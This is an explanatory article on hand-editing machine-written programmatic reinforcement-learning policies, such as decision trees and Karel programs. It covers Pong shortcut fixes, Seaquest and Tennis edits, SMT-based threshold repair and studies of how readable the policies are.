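# Editing Learned Policies by Hand: Merging Expert Knowledge into Machine-Written Decision Programs

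## What is a machine-written policy, and why would anyone edit it by hand?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act by trial and error. At each step it observes the *state* of its surroundings, picks an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that is higher when things go well. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means finding a policy that collects a lot of reward over time. Most learned policies are neural networks. Some researchers instead have the machine produce a *programmatic policy*, which is a readable program such as a few lines of if-then code, a decision tree or a list of rules. A person can open this program in a text editor, work out why it acts as it does, and change it. A *hand edit* is a change a person makes directly to the program's text or structure.

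The standard toy example is CartPole. A pole is hinged to a cart on a short track, and the controller must keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart left or right. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity (how fast it is tipping). The controller earns one point for every time step the pole stays up. An attempt ends when the pole tips too far, the cart leaves the track, or time runs out.

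A programmatic policy for this task might look as follows. It is an invented example, with angles in radians and positive numbers meaning "to the right":

```
def act(cart_position, cart_speed, pole_angle, pole_speed):
    if pole_angle > 0.05:   return RIGHT
    if pole_angle < -0.05:  return LEFT
    if pole_speed > 0:      return RIGHT
    return LEFT
```

The computer runs these lines at every time step and stops at the first test that is true. If the pole leans more than about three degrees to the right, the cart moves right to get back underneath it, and likewise on the left. When the pole is nearly vertical, the program chooses based on which way the pole is tipping. The variable `cart_position` appears only in the first line, so nothing here keeps the cart from running off the end of the track. Someone reading the program can see roughly where to add a line to prevent that.

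Learned programs for CartPole can be shorter still. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, print one with a single test, which scores 500, the maximum:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*cart_position - 2.1*cart_speed
         - 6.6*pole_angle - 2.3*pole_speed > 0:  LEFT   else:  RIGHT
```

A program can be easy to read without its logic being obvious. Here, the sign on the cart's position looks wrong at first, because the further right the cart is, the more readily the program pushes it further right. But that push tips the pole to the left, and the cart then has to move left to catch it, which brings the cart back towards the middle. An editor who "corrected" the sign would remove this centering effect, which the five-line program lacks.

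### The language comes first

Before a machine can write a program, somebody has to settle which words it may use. A *domain-specific language* (DSL) is a small programming language that fixes the tests, actions and control structures available. Much of the research on programmatic policies uses the language of Karel, a teaching robot from the early 1980s that walks around a walled grid and picks up or puts down markers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, print the whole grammar, and with the punctuation tidied up it fits in a few lines:

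```
action      a :=  move | turnLeft | turnRight | putMarker | pickMarker
perception  h :=  frontIsClear | leftIsClear | rightIsClear
                  | markersPresent | noMarkersPresent
condition   b :=  h | not h
statement   s :=  a | s s | if b: s | if b: s else: s
                  | while b: s | repeat n: s        (n from 0 to 19)
```

The vertical bar means "or". Since a statement may contain other statements, these few lines generate an endless supply of programs. Here is a small one, again invented:

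```
while frontIsClear:
    if markersPresent:  putMarker
    move
```

Karel walks along a row to the wall and adds a marker wherever one already lies. Unlike the CartPole rule, which starts from the top at every time step, this program runs once and issues a sequence of actions. It also has a bug that a careful reader can find. The loop ends as soon as Karel reaches the wall, so Karel doesn't add a marker in the last cell even if one is already there. Copying the middle line to the end of the program fixes the bug.

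The choice of language limits the editor as much as the learner. Karel's language has no variables or helper functions (*Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, 2019), so a person who wants the robot to keep a running count of its markers cannot write that directly. The language that Hu and colleagues use for CartPole is narrower in another way, because it has no loops. Each program is a chain of if-then-else choices over weighted sums of the inputs.

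*Program synthesis* is the automatic construction of a program from rewards, examples or a description. For policies, researchers have taken three main routes.

### Copying a neural network

Programs are awkward to train because changing one word may wreck a program's behaviour or leave it exactly as it was, whereas an algorithm can improve a network through small changes to its weights that raise the reward. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) first trained a network, called the *oracle*, and then searched for a program whose actions stay close to the network's. Matching another policy's actions is a simpler goal than maximising reward over a long run. Training one policy to reproduce another's choices is called *distillation*, and it can turn a network into a program or a program into a network.

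One machine-written policy controls the accelerator of a simulated racing car. It uses only two of the 29 available sensors, which measure the car's position across the track and its engine speed. The program tests whether the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and its two branches differ only in their target engine speed, which is 0.44 if the car is on the line and 0.40 otherwise. Someone who wants the car to drive more cautiously can see which numbers to try changing first.

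A program fitted to a recording of an oracle never copies it perfectly, so it can get into states the recording doesn't cover. Verma and colleagues give the example of a half-finished steering program that drives into a wall. The oracle never does that, so the recording has no examples of what to do when a car is heading at a wall. The usual remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). DAgger runs the imperfect program, records the states it reaches, queries the oracle for what it would have done in those states, adds the answers to the data and fits the program again.

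Plain DAgger treats every disagreement with the oracle as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed that with an algorithm named VIPER, which gives each state a weight:

```
weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)
```

V(s) is the total reward the oracle can expect from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then carries on as usual. The weight is therefore how much reward the oracle would lose by taking the worst possible action in that state. For example, with made-up numbers for CartPole, when the pole is upright and still, the oracle might expect 150 more points, or 149 after a push in the wrong direction, because it can easily recover. The weight is then 1. When the pole is about to fall, the right push might still lead to 150 points and the wrong one to 3, for a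 weight of 147. The second state then appears 147 times as often in the data from which VIPER builds its program.

That program is a decision tree. Each internal node compares one input with a cutoff value, and each leaf holds an action. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Let the current policy act for a number of episodes (in the first round this is the oracle itself) and record the states.
2. Label every state with the oracle's action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
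3. Draw a new sample from the data, picking states in proportion to their weight.
4. Fit a tree to the sample with CART, a standard method that repeatedly splits the data on whichever input and cutoff best separate the actions.
5. Repeat, and at the end keep the tree that does best in testing.

Printing the tree as code is then mechanical, since every node becomes an `if` and every leaf a `return`.

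Bastani and colleagues construct a small example to show why counting disagreements with the oracle misleads. One policy matches the oracle in every state it visits except one and earns no reward, while another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly full reward. In practice, VIPER's advantage was that it produced smaller trees. On a version of the video game Pong with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, and DAgger without the weights needed 7,967. On a variant of CartPole where the cart must also travel to the right, a tree with one test and two leaves earned the full 200 points.

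Still, 769 nodes is a lot to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always trace which tests led to an action in a deep VIPER tree, but that nobody could work through such a tree unaided. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, likewise find that programs extracted from networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably. Imitating the network more closely can make the program even larger. In *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022), four rounds of imitation yielded a one-line program that swings a pendulum up and balances it. By round 56 the program had grown to 121 tokens (function calls and their arguments) and resembled the network more closely, but it performed only slightly better. The program from round four is surely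 the better choice for someone who plans to edit it.

### Searching by reward

An oracle also limits the policies that imitate it, and a tree cannot express a loop. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used neither in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*. Their system, LEAPS, searches for Karel programs using only the reward, and it works in two stages.

The first stage does not involve any particular task. Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random Karel programs, used 35,000 for training and kept the rest for validation and testing. They trained one network to compress a program into a list of numbers and another to turn the numbers back into a program. Programs that look different can do the same thing, as `repeat 2: move` and `move move` do, so the training also penalises differences in what the original and reconstructed programs do when run.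 As a result, programs with similar numbers tend to behave alike, rather than merely being spelled alike.

The second stage searches the map with the Cross Entropy Method. The computer picks a batch of points, decodes each into a program, runs the programs on the task and records their rewards. It repeats this, each time shifting its sampling towards the points that scored well, until the search settles or the budget runs out.

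Loops turned out to matter a great deal. On a task where Karel has to climb a staircase, LEAPS scored a perfect 1.00 and a VIPER tree 0.02, since the solution is a short routine repeated until the robot reaches its goal. The same program, unchanged, also scored 1.00 on a staircase in a 100 by 100 grid. LEAPS did worse where the right program is long. On a task that requires collecting a marker from every cell it managed 0.45 against 0.90 for an ordinary neural network, and Trivedi and colleagues put this down to the random training programs, few of which were as complicated as the one needed. (They also had people repair some of the weaker programs by hand, which raised the scores.)

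Those results are from 2021, and search methods have advanced since. By 2024 the best Karel scores came from hill climbing on the program itself, which replaces a piece at random and keeps the change if the reward goes up. According to Liu and colleagues, this still took tens of millions of program runs. Hu and colleagues found their CartPole rule by training a weighted blend of all programs up to a certain depth. The blend can be adjusted in small steps, as in ordinary network training, and they push it to settle on a single program as training proceeds. An earlier method kept the blend until training ended and then extracted the most likely program. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, that extraction removed branches the policy depended on, and further training never made up the loss.

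### Asking a language model

The newest method is to have a large language model write the code from a description of the task. Liu and colleagues asked for Python that obeyed Karel's restrictions and then converted it to Karel, because language models are trained on a great deal of Python and hardly any Karel. They used the resulting programs as starting points for hill climbing. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) use Python directly instead of a special language. A model writes a controller for a video game and revises the code based on the results of a round. The finished program then plays without the model.

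### Reasons to edit

Whichever route produced it, the program reflects the reward, the data and the environment it came from, and any of these can be off.

Sometimes the program has learned the wrong goal. Bastani and colleagues had a CartPole network and a decision tree copied from it that both earned perfect scores, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of bringing the pole to rest upright. The reward depended only on keeping the pole above a certain height, so that was all the policies learned to do. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by training a new tree from a different oracle. When the missing goal is easy to state, adding it to the program by hand may be quicker.

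An expert may also know something that the training data lacked. DAgger reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. When a partly trained program reaches an unusual state, its advice comes from an oracle that may rarely have been in that state, and *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* warns that the oracle can be wrong there too. Bastani and colleagues found a case of missing knowledge in a simplified Pong, where an automatic checker showed that the paddle could miss a ball starting near the edge of the screen. They added one node at the top of the tree to handle that case.

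A program may also need editing because conditions change after training. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flaps through gaps between pipes. They took finished programs and altered the game's physics in eight ways. The programs kept working unchanged under stronger gravity, added drag or a narrower gap. They failed under the other five changes, but refitting only their numerical constants restored full survival in three of those cases. When gravity pointed upwards, no choice of constants helped, because the program's structure was wrong for the new game. An automatic search did the refitting here, but a person editing a program by hand would also need to change only the constants in some cases and the rules in others.

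### Why not edit the network?

A neural network can have all of these faults, but an owner who opens its file finds only numbers. The Atari policies that Kundu (2026) trained in *Same Fix, Different Weights* are tiny networks, yet each contains 13,586 weights. No single weight stands for "the cart is near the end of the track". Most weights affect the choice of action in many states, so a change that fixes one situation is liable to disturb others. The usual options are to retrain the network with a different reward or more data, or to leave it alone and put a hand-written rule in front of it.

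In 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that a language model, GPT-6 Astra, could repair small networks when given their weights as text, and Kundu repeated the core of the study with Claude Opus 5.5. A single round of edits took a policy for MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, from 0% to 100% success over 1,024 episodes. Language models can therefore edit the weights of some networks directly. But the repaired networks all implement controllers already known from textbooks, so the models seem to have written in a remembered solution rather than corrected a rule they found in the network. They were less successful at reading weights. Kundu trained a network on CartPole, disguised its shape with unused inputs and surplus actions, and asked the model what task the network was for. It answered wrongly in all 14 attempts. A person would presumably find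 the weights even harder to read. By contrast, the CartPole program from Hu and colleagues has five constants, four of them attached to a named quantity.

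## What forms does a hand edit take?

People have changed programmatic policies in at least five ways, from replacing one word to pointing out a mistake and letting a solver fix it. Three of these come from INTERPRETER, which Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues presented in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Like VIPER, INTERPRETER copies a neural network into a decision tree, but it also takes several steps to keep the tree short, then prints it as Python.

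It first drops every input that never changes, such as the horizontal position of a paddle in Pong. In Seaquest, a submarine game, this cuts the inputs from 172 to 54. It then adds the difference between every pair of remaining inputs, so that a single test can compare `Player.y - Ball.y` with a cutoff. A tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate this comparison in a series of small steps, and on the Atari games no such tree came close to the network's score. It then runs ten rounds of DAgger, each with 10,000 game steps, to produce ten trees with a fixed maximum number of leaves, and keeps the best one as the program. The whole process takes a few minutes on a laptop processor.

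Kohler and colleagues also tried giving more weight to critical states, as VIPER does, but this didn't change how well trees of a given size played. That contradicts what Bastani and colleagues found on their own version of Pong, possibly because the difference tests already make the trees compact. With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's programs matched or beat the network on six of eight Atari games.

### Swapping an input

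In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay, so its paddle is nearly always level with the ball. A learner can therefore score well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

The usual way to check what a network attends to is an importance map, a picture that highlights the parts of the screen that most influence its choice. For networks trained on Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seems sensible. But the problem was how the networks used these objects, which importance maps don't show.

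Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the shortcut using agents called SCoBots. A SCoBot turns the screen into a list of objects, computes relations between them such as distances and speeds, and chooses an action with a decision tree over those quantities. They traced the path through the tree for one Pong position and saw that the choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. They then ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded positions every ten frames, and measured a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. Kohler and colleagues reported 99.9%. The ball sometimes flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

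To confirm the finding, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it in play. Neural networks and SCoBots that had beaten the ordinary game both dropped to the level of random play.

INTERPRETER's Pong program contains the same shortcut, in one of its six tests. The lines below use the action names from a survey in which 19 practitioners rated the program. The program reaches them when its own paddle is not too far above the ball and the ball is roughly in the opponent's half:

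```
# before
if Enemy.y <= 0.25:   return DOWN
else:                 return UP

# after
if Ball.y <= 0.25:    return DOWN
else:                 return UP
```

The edit changed nothing else, so the cutoff stayed at 0.25. A high correlation means only that two quantities rise and fall together, and they could still have different scales or typical values. Keeping the old cutoff is safe when the new input also takes about the same values as the old one, which is worth checking before swapping an input elsewhere.

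Kohler and colleagues tested the edited program on ordinary Pong and on a variant, LazyEnemy, in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain that one byte of the game's memory holds the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is travelling towards the learner. Whenever it is positive, the software overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value. The opponent's paddle then gives no information about the ball just when the learner needs it. A frozen opponent makes the game easier, if anything, so a fall in score is good evidence that the learner relied on a shortcut.

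The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before and avoided the drop on LazyEnemy. Nobody had to retrain anything.

### Putting a rule on top

The manual for Seaquest tells the player to rescue as many divers as possible. The player steers a submarine, picks up divers, brings them to the surface, and meanwhile dodges or shoots sharks and enemy submarines. INTERPRETER's 32-node program mostly shot things, as did the network it copied. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the start:

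```
if diver_0.x > 0:     # added by hand
    return UP
...                   # the learned program, unchanged
```

One form is the *override rule*, a hand-written rule that the computer tries first and that decides the action whenever its condition holds. After one was added to a program that steers a submarine, the share of games in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

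The added line uses the name `diver_0` without defining it, and the learned part of the program refers only to a `Diver_1`, with a capital letter. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool that supplies the object positions. This tool treats divers swimming in the sea and divers already collected as separate kinds of object. The edit was meant to bring collected divers to the surface, so `diver_0` is most likely the first diver on board, and `diver_0.x > 0` then means "at least one diver is on board". If it meant a diver still in the water, the submarine would rise whenever one appeared, even with the diver below it, and the program would be unlikely to reach 98.5%.

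A rule's *firing region* is the set of states in which it decides the action. This rule's firing region is probably every state with a diver on board. In those states the submarine goes straight up, and none of the learned lines for dodging and shooting run.

Kohler and colleagues report no game score for the edited program, even in the appendix that prints it. The omission matters because the edit may well have lowered the score, though it clearly achieved what it was measured on. *Graying the black box* (2016), an early study of what Atari-playing networks learn, explains that shooting an enemy in Seaquest earns points at once, while divers earn points only after the player has collected six and brought them to the surface. A player who surfaces with fewer than six loses one diver. A submarine that heads for the surface as soon as it has its first diver will therefore seldom have six on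 board, and it loses shooting time on every trip.

An editor who cared about the bonus could wait for the sixth diver instead. Counting from zero, that would be something like:

```
if diver_5.x > 0:
    return UP
```

Nobody has tested this version. It would also need a second rule for surfacing when the oxygen runs low. The original edit has little need for one because it triggers surfacing so often.

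### Splitting the task in two

INTERPRETER did badly at Tennis. The Atari version resembles Pong, but the players can also move towards and away from the net, and neither a 32-node nor a 64-node program matched the network. Kohler and colleagues noticed that the network's strategy splits into two, one for playing above the net on the screen and one for playing below it. They had INTERPRETER produce a separate 32-node program for each end and joined the two with a single test. Written out, the result has this form:

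```
if player.y - enemy.y > 0:   return program_for_one_end(state)
else:                        return program_for_other_end(state)
```

The joined program beat both the 32-node and the 64-node programs. The comparison with the 64-node program is more informative because the two 32-node programs total 64 nodes. A single tree could have had almost the same structure without a hand edit, since `player.y - enemy.y` is one of the differences that INTERPRETER lets a tree test.

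The fitted tree probably failed to separate the two ends of the court because CART, the tree-fitting method, picks each split for its immediate benefit. The player's end of the court does little to predict the next action until the ball's position is also known, so CART passes over that test at the top of the tree, even though it would make later splits more useful. A person who has watched a few games can see immediately that the two ends need different play.

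The machine does more work for this edit than for the first two because it has to refit both halves. The person contributes one line of code and the idea behind it.

### Removing a concept and retraining

Delfosse and colleagues dealt with the Pong shortcut in a more thorough way. Because a SCoBot works from an explicit list of objects and relations, a person can delete an entry before training. They removed the opponent from the list:

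```
# before
objects = [player, ball, enemy]

# after
objects = [player, ball]
```

(The code is a simplified illustration.) They then trained the agent from scratch. It scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the SCoBot with the full list, 16.4 for a neural network, and −20.7 for a random player, so ignoring its opponent did not lower its score. The retrained agent could also play the version with the invisible opponent, where the full-list SCoBot and the neural network had collapsed.

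Deleting a concept is slower than swapping an input because it requires training a new agent. Training the reduced Pong agent took 5 hours and 42 minutes, whereas replacing `Enemy.y` takes seconds. But deletion guarantees that no line of the new program refers to the concept, while a swap corrects only the lines the editor finds. That guarantee is more valuable when the program has hundreds of tests instead of six.

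SCoBots' best-known other correction, in the game Kangaroo, worked differently. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from some monkeys, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so that is what agents learn to do. No misleading input is to blame here. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey and trained again. Stripped to its core, their code runs:

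```
if platform % 2 == 0:   reward = -player.dx    # even floor: go left
else:                   reward =  player.dx    # odd floor: go right
reward -= player.dy / 5                        # go up
```

Here `dx` and `dy` are the kangaroo's latest movements across and down the screen, and the floors are numbered from the top. With this reward, the agent completed the level in 100% of evaluation games, and its score rose from 2,777 to 4,050.

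Strictly speaking, this edits the training rather than the program, and as with other hand-written rewards, a learner may satisfy the reward in unintended ways. This happened to Delfosse and colleagues in Skiing, where the player must pass between pairs of flags. They added a reward for getting close to the flags, but the agent learned to stop between them and stay there, so they had to add a second reward for speed.

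Removing concepts can also do harm. The table gives scores for four games, each averaged over three training runs. In Skiing, a score closer to zero is better.

| Game | SCoBot before guidance | SCoBot after guidance | Neural network | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | Opponent removed |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | Reward for progress added; some inputs and actions removed |
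| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | Two rewards added; some inputs removed |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | Past positions, speeds and other inputs removed |

In Boxing, the people who pruned the list of concepts removed past positions and speeds because they judged them unimportant. The agent did much worse without these concepts, so that judgment was presumably wrong. Deleting a concept assumes that the task doesn't require it, and only retraining the agent will show whether that is true.

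A program can still have other shortcuts after one is found. In 2025, Blüml and colleagues tested agents on about 30 altered versions of 17 Atari games, most of them simplified. Every type of agent scored lower on the altered games. SCoBots had the smallest drop, at 20% overall, which is encouraging for readable policies but still leaves many shortcuts to find.

### Marking the moment

A person can often see that a robot has done the wrong thing without knowing which number in its program to change. *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2018) presents a method for this situation. The person replays a recording of the robot, marks a moment and states what the robot should have done. A solver then works out new thresholds.

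Their main example is a robot that plays football. Thresholds in its program determine when it switches between a few behaviours, such as going to the ball and kicking it. People wrote this program, but the method could also work on many learned programs, because it needs only a readable program made of comparisons with adjustable numbers.

In a simplified version, the robot changes from "go to the ball" to "kick" when four conditions hold. In the recording, the ball lay 30 units ahead of the robot and 40 to the side, and the robot failed to kick. The person marks that moment and selects "kick". The solver fills in the recorded measurements, leaving only the thresholds open:

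```
aiming error:     π/60 < aimMargin              π/50          true
distance:           50 < maxDist                80            true
sideways offset:    40 < maxDist × sin(30°)     80 × 0.5      false
time:                5 > 2 + kickTimeout        2 + 2         true
```

The third condition fails because 40 is not less than 40. Raising `maxDist` from 80 to 80.5 makes the right-hand side 40.25, so the robot kicks. The solver treats the 30-degree viewing angle as fixed because it is inside a sine function, which this kind of solver can't handle.

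With several marked moments, one set of thresholds may not satisfy them all. Holtz and colleagues therefore state the repair as an optimisation problem. There are m adjustable thresholds and n corrections, and δ stands for the change to a threshold:

```
minimise    w1 + ... + wn  +  |δ1| + ... + |δm|

where for each correction i
    either  wi = 0   and the new thresholds give the marked behaviour
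    or      wi = H   and the correction goes unmet
```

H is the penalty for ignoring a correction. When H is large, the solver satisfies as many corrections as it can, even if that requires big changes to the thresholds. When H is small, it ignores any correction that would move them too far. This is a MaxSMT (maximum satisfiability modulo theories) problem, in which a solver satisfies as many logical conditions as possible with the lowest total penalty.

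Holtz and colleagues compared the solver with a human expert who had 30 minutes with full access to the code and a simulator. The first three rows below come from the 2018 paper. The last row, for a simulated car that overtakes slower traffic, comes from a longer version, *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2020).

| Program | Thresholds | Corrections marked | Success before | After the expert | After the solver |
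|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker (shoots at goal) | 12 | 2 | 42% | 44% | 89% |
| Deflector (one-touch passing) | 5 | 3 | 1% | 65% | 80% |
| Docker (parks at a charger) | 9 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Overtaking car | 5 | 2 | 50.4% | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The tests covered thousands of situations that nobody had marked, so two or three corrections improved results well beyond the situations they addressed. In a separate comparison on the attacker, an exhaustive search over combinations of six thresholds also reached 89%, but it took 1,300 hours of computing, while the solver took 10 milliseconds.

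With the thresholds from simulation, a real robot scored on about a quarter of 90 shots. Three corrections raised this to 73%, and two more raised it to about 85%. A more elaborate attacker, which the team had tuned by hand for the RoboCup 2017 robot football competition, scored on about 75% of the same shots.

The method is weaker when the robot acts too early. If it kicks before it is in position, the person marks the moment as "don't kick yet". The solver makes the smallest change that satisfies this, so the robot waits one more time step and then kicks, still too early. In the 2020 experiments, a correction of this kind changed the attacker's success rate from 78.5% to 78.6%, which is no more than noise.

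Holtz and colleagues addressed this by simulating what would have happened if the robot had held off, and letting the person say when it should kick. This turned one mark into 26 instructions not to kick and one to kick. The success rate then fell slightly, to 78.3%, because the new thresholds also ruled out kicks that had been fine. When a person marks only mistakes, the solver has no reason to preserve what already works. Telling the solver which part of the condition to change brought the rate to 82.4%, and adding 20 examples of good kicks to preserve brought it to 82.6%.

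In more recent work, a person or program still points out what is wrong, and a separate procedure decides what to change. In *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (2026), a language model proposes edits to a table of target actions. Other code checks that each edit is of a permitted type, scores the candidates, chooses one and audits it on held-out data.

Researchers now repair neural robot policies in a comparable way, but the edits are much larger than the one-number change in Holtz and colleagues' worked example. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) compares ways to repair a policy that made a robot let go of objects too soon. The smallest repair changes 1,024 stored values, and the largest changes more than 505 million, about 15% of the model.

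### Where these edits run out

All the Atari edits rely on inputs with names like `Ball.y`. OCAtari reads these inputs from the memory of the emulator, the software that imitates the game console, rather than from the screen. The console has only 128 bytes of memory. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues worked out which bytes hold which positions by comparing them with the objects on the screen and by changing bytes to see what moved.

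Reading the game's memory gives the editor nearly perfect information, which a robot with a camera would not have. When Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues scored object detection on seven games, from 0 to 100, reading the memory averaged 94, while two neural networks that had to find the objects in the image averaged 77 and 31. If the system mistakes a shark for a diver, a correct rule about divers will send the submarine the wrong way, and the program's text won't show why.

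An editor also can't refer to something that isn't on the list of inputs. Kohler and colleagues give the example of Seaquest's oxygen bar. If the bar is missing, no program can respond to it, whether a person or a machine wrote the rule. The walls in Ms. Pac-Man cause a similar problem, because object detectors tend to treat them as background, but the player needs to know where they are to get through the maze.

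For some tasks, there is no good program to edit. INTERPRETER matched the neural network on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but even with 64 nodes its programs could not control the one-legged Hopper or the two-legged Walker2d. Allowing more nodes might help, but it would make the programs harder to read.

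## Can people read these programs and improve them?

Researchers who had built the system made most of the edits described so far, and they knew which fault they were fixing. Someone new to a program may be able to follow its steps but not to predict its behaviour or improve it.

*Following* a program means working out which action it picks in a given state. A person can follow the one-line CartPole rule from Hu and colleagues by multiplying four measurements by their weights, adding everything up and checking the sign. *Predicting* a program's behaviour means knowing what will happen as it runs, for instance that this rule steers the cart back towards the middle of the track. *Improving* a program means finding a change that makes it perform better.

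A reader can do the arithmetic correctly without predicting that movement back to the middle. Someone might also improve a program they barely understand by trying changes and keeping whichever scores best. So researchers can't infer much about the other two abilities from a study of one, and most have looked only at how easy the programs are to read.

### Scoring readability

In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from four methods. The practitioners rated how easily they could tell which inputs matter, how the policy uses each input, and whether it picks the right action for the right reason. INTERPRETER's Python program got the highest marks on every question. NUDGE, which writes policies as logical rules, came second.

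These ratings are opinions. Nobody asked the practitioners to predict what the program would do in a particular position or to fix anything, so someone who misread it could have rated it just as highly. The program was also easy to read, with six tests for one of the simplest Atari games. Kohler and colleagues call the survey limited and want to include people from outside machine learning.

They also estimated readability without human participants, by measuring how long a computer takes to choose an action. They reasoned that a policy requiring less computation should be easier to understand. INTERPRETER's programs took 79 microseconds on average and the neural networks took 466. But INTERPRETER's trees took 236 microseconds when they ran in scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, instead of as plain Python. Turning a tree into Python doesn't change what it tests, so that threefold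 difference comes from the software and has little to do with readability.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) is a large-scale evaluation of small programs distilled from expert networks. It scores them on stand-ins for *simulatability*, which is how well a person can work out a policy's action from the state. Making policies more readable did not necessarily lower their performance, and sometimes raised it. No single type of policy had the best balance of readability and performance on every task, so a decision tree isn't always the best choice for someone who wants an editable policy.

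Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, used language models in place of human readers. Their method works as follows:

1. One copy of GPT-4 reads a program and explains it in ordinary language, without going through it line by line.
2. Another copy checks the explanation for programming jargon. If it finds any, the first copy has to try again.
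3. A third copy, which sees the explanation but not the program, writes a new program from it.
4. The researchers run both programs and measure how similarly they behave, usually from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

The third copy gets five attempts, and the best one counts. For a set of programs, the final score is the average:

```
score = average over all programs p of  similarity(p, rebuild(explain(p)))
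```

Step 2 is there because a language model could otherwise dictate any program piece by piece, even a neural network with all its weights. The copy would then be perfect even if nobody could understand the original.

Bashir and colleagues tried this on 20 machine-written and 10 human-written programs for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight. Similarity was hard to measure because many of the actions in a match involve workers collecting resources, so two programs with completely different battle plans can agree on most of their actions. The researchers therefore also compared who won each match and which units each program built.

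To check that the score measures readability, the researchers added lines of code that have no effect, either 10 or 23 to the machine-written programs and either 38 or 71 to the human-written ones. Scores fell as they added more lines.

The score can therefore detect clutter, but no human readers took part, so it is unclear how well the score matches what people understand. Bashir and colleagues point out that a language model may draw on more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner has, so it may be able to interpret a program that would confuse the beginner. They regard studies with real users as the gold standard. The score also depends on which model is used. A model from 2026 could probably rebuild programs that GPT-4 could not, which would raise the scores without making the programs any easier for people to understand.

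Recent work still tends to postpone tests on people. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) aim to learn strategies that human players can understand and use to play better. They note that researchers have paid much more attention to learning such strategies than to whether players understand them. They leave tests with players for later and propose two substitutes, a program's size and its number of "cognitive chunks", roughly the separate ideas a reader has to take in. Hu and colleagues also leave human studies to future work, and warn that people may trust a program too much because its code is readable, even though nobody has validated how it behaves.

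### Three newcomers edit Karel programs

Trivedi and colleagues tested whether people could improve machine-written programs. They picked three Karel tasks that LEAPS had not fully solved. In TopOff, the robot adds a marker wherever one already lies. In FourCorner, it puts a marker in each corner of the grid, and in Harvester it collects a marker from every cell. For each task, they ran LEAPS five times and took the program with the median score.

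Three people edited these programs. All could program, but none knew Karel's language or the tasks. They had 30 minutes per program, which included learning the language and working out what the program did. They could ask for clarification but not for advice on how to raise the score.

The participants first tried to improve each program with at most five edits, then tried again with at most three. An edit meant adding, removing or changing one action or one control statement, such as an `if` or a `repeat`. The table gives the three participants' average score, with the standard deviation in brackets. A perfect score is 1.

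| Task | Learned program | With three edits | With five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 (0.07) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 (0.35) | 0.92 (0.12) |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 (0.05) | 0.89 (0.00) |

Trivedi and colleagues summarise this as an average improvement of 97% with three edits and 125% with five. Much of that comes from FourCorner, where the starting score was so low that five edits improved it by 268%. In absolute terms, the average score over the three tasks rose from 0.53 to 0.85 with three edits and 0.94 with five, which is still a large gain for half an hour's work by newcomers.

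The learned FourCorner program took one step, turned right more than twenty times, put down a single marker and stopped. One participant solved the task with three edits, which brought in two `repeat` statements and a `move`. With the punctuation tidied up, the end of the program changed like this:

```
# before
putMarker
turnRight
turnRight

# after
repeat 4:
    repeat 9:
        move
    putMarker
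    turnRight
turnRight
```

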